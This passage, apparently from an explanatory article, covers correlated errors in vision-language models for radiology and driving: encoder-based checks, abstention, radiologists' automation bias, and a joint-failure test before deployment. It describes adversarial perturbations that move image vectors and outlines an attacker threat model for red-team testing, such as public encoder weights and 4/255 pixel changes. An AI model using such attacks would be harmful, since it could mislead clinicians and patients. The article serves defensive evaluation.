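The reliability of this check depends on which encoder compares the images. Suppose an attack has moved the dog photograph's vector close to that of a boat. If the comparison uses the attacked encoder, the photograph and the drawing will have similar vectors, and the false caption will pass. A separately trained encoder is more reliable, provided the perturbation doesn't transfer to it. Even then, the method is better at catching errors about the whole scene than errors about details. Two chest X-rays can look almost alike even if only one shows a small fracture, and a generator will never reproduce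 the patient's anatomy from a sentence. A similarity threshold low enough to tolerate the differences in anatomy would let many clinical errors through.

A model can also abstain (decline to answer) when it is uncertain. This works only if wrong outputs come with a usable sign of uncertainty, which was often missing in the tests by Sui and colleagues and in Alpamayo's explanations.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* combines the model's confidence with a measure of how much its output depends on the image. Errors were most frequent where both were low. A considerable number also occurred where confidence was high but the output barely depended on the image, and a rule based on confidence alone would miss these errors. Measuring image dependence does not protect against attacks that perturb the image, because an output changed by the perturbation depends very strongly on the image.

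Which component triggers abstention also matters for linked errors. If the captioner and the answering model estimate their uncertainty from the same visual vectors, a displacement in those vectors can produce high confidence estimates for both, so neither abstains. A separately trained detector that checks image quality before the VLM runs shares less with the two models.

### A human reader who looks first

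A radiologist who studies the X-ray before seeing any output has only the image in common with the model. A perturbation optimised on CLIP will not normally change what the radiologist sees, but poor exposure or patient movement may mislead both. Human reading therefore protects better against attacks on the encoder than against poor image quality.

A radiologist is an independent check on the model only if they read the image before the caption. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, or to stop looking once the machine has reported nothing. In experiments on mammograms, wrong suggestions have lowered the accuracy of both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. If a radiologist reads the caption first, an error by the model can therefore cause an error by the radiologist.

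Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 per cent of images, and the radiologist alone would be wrong on 5 per cent, independently of the model. Both are then wrong on 0.5 per cent. If the radiologist sees the output first and adopts half of the model's errors, both are wrong on 5.25 per cent:

$$0.10 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05) = 0.0525$$

Radiologists may well adopt a larger share of the program's errors when three of its outputs agree, since people tend to trust a claim more when several sources confirm it. To keep the radiologist's reading independent, the program can hide its outputs until the radiologist has recorded a finding. This takes longer, and the radiologist may still abandon a correct finding after seeing the outputs. A hospital should therefore keep both the first and the final finding, to count how often the program led the radiologist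 to replace a correct finding with a wrong one.

### A joint-failure test before deployment

A developer can measure most of these risks by running every task on the same images. The images should come from the hospitals or roads where the system will operate, and the prompts should match what its users will see. Experts need to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. For a caption, that could be reporting a false finding or omitting an important one, with clinicians judging the caption instead of a word-overlap score.

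The test begins with clean images, because the model may already make linked errors on them. The developer then adds realistic damage, such as metal streaks in CT images or fog and darkness in car camera images. Both kinds of image also get the compression that the system itself applies. The test needs several random versions of each damaged image and a separate count of the errors that existed before the damage.

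An adversarial test requires a description of what the attacker can do and knows, because without one, a low failure rate could simply mean that the attack was weak. For example, an attacker might be able to edit the file before upload, have the encoder's public weights, be able to change each pixel value by 4/255, and know which safeguards are in place. A second attacker might be able to write visible text but have no weights. An unoptimised disturbance of the same size as the attack should serve as a control.

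The table below shows how results for two outputs could be reported. Its values come from the opening example, with φ = 0.5 and the same wrong content in 90 per cent of joint failures. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses the measures of overlap and matching content to compare models that label political speeches. These measures apply equally well to two outputs of one VLM.

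| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task failure rate | Images on which one given output is wrong | 10% |
| Joint failure rate | Images on which both outputs are wrong | 5.5% |
| Error overlap | Joint failures as a share of images with at least one wrong output | 38% |
| Matching wrong content | Share of joint failures in which both outputs make the same error | 90% |
| Hidden errors | Images on which both outputs agree on a wrong finding | 5% |
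| Disagreements | Images that the system would pass to a person | 10% |

The rate of hidden errors matters most to the clinician, because comparing the two outputs cannot reveal them. The developer should recalculate this rate with each safeguard switched on. A second model that is right on 95 per cent of images but catches few hidden errors adds cost and false reassurance. With three or more outputs, the developer also needs to count how often all of them fail.

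Existing regulations and guidance cover parts of such a test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against inputs designed to make a model err, and it mentions redundancy as one way to make systems robust. It also requires them to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends performance results for relevant groups of patients and lists manipulated inputs among the security threats. For vehicles, Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite ISO 21448, which calls for safety under the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Under general requirements like these, a manufacturer could still test each output separately, or present two outputs from one encoder as redundancy.

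The number of images tested limits how low an error rate a developer can claim. If no hidden error occurs in n independent images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 500 images, that is 0.6 per cent. To support a claim of fewer than one hidden error per 1,000 images, a developer would need about 3,000 images with no hidden errors, for each kind of damage and each attacker that the claim covers.
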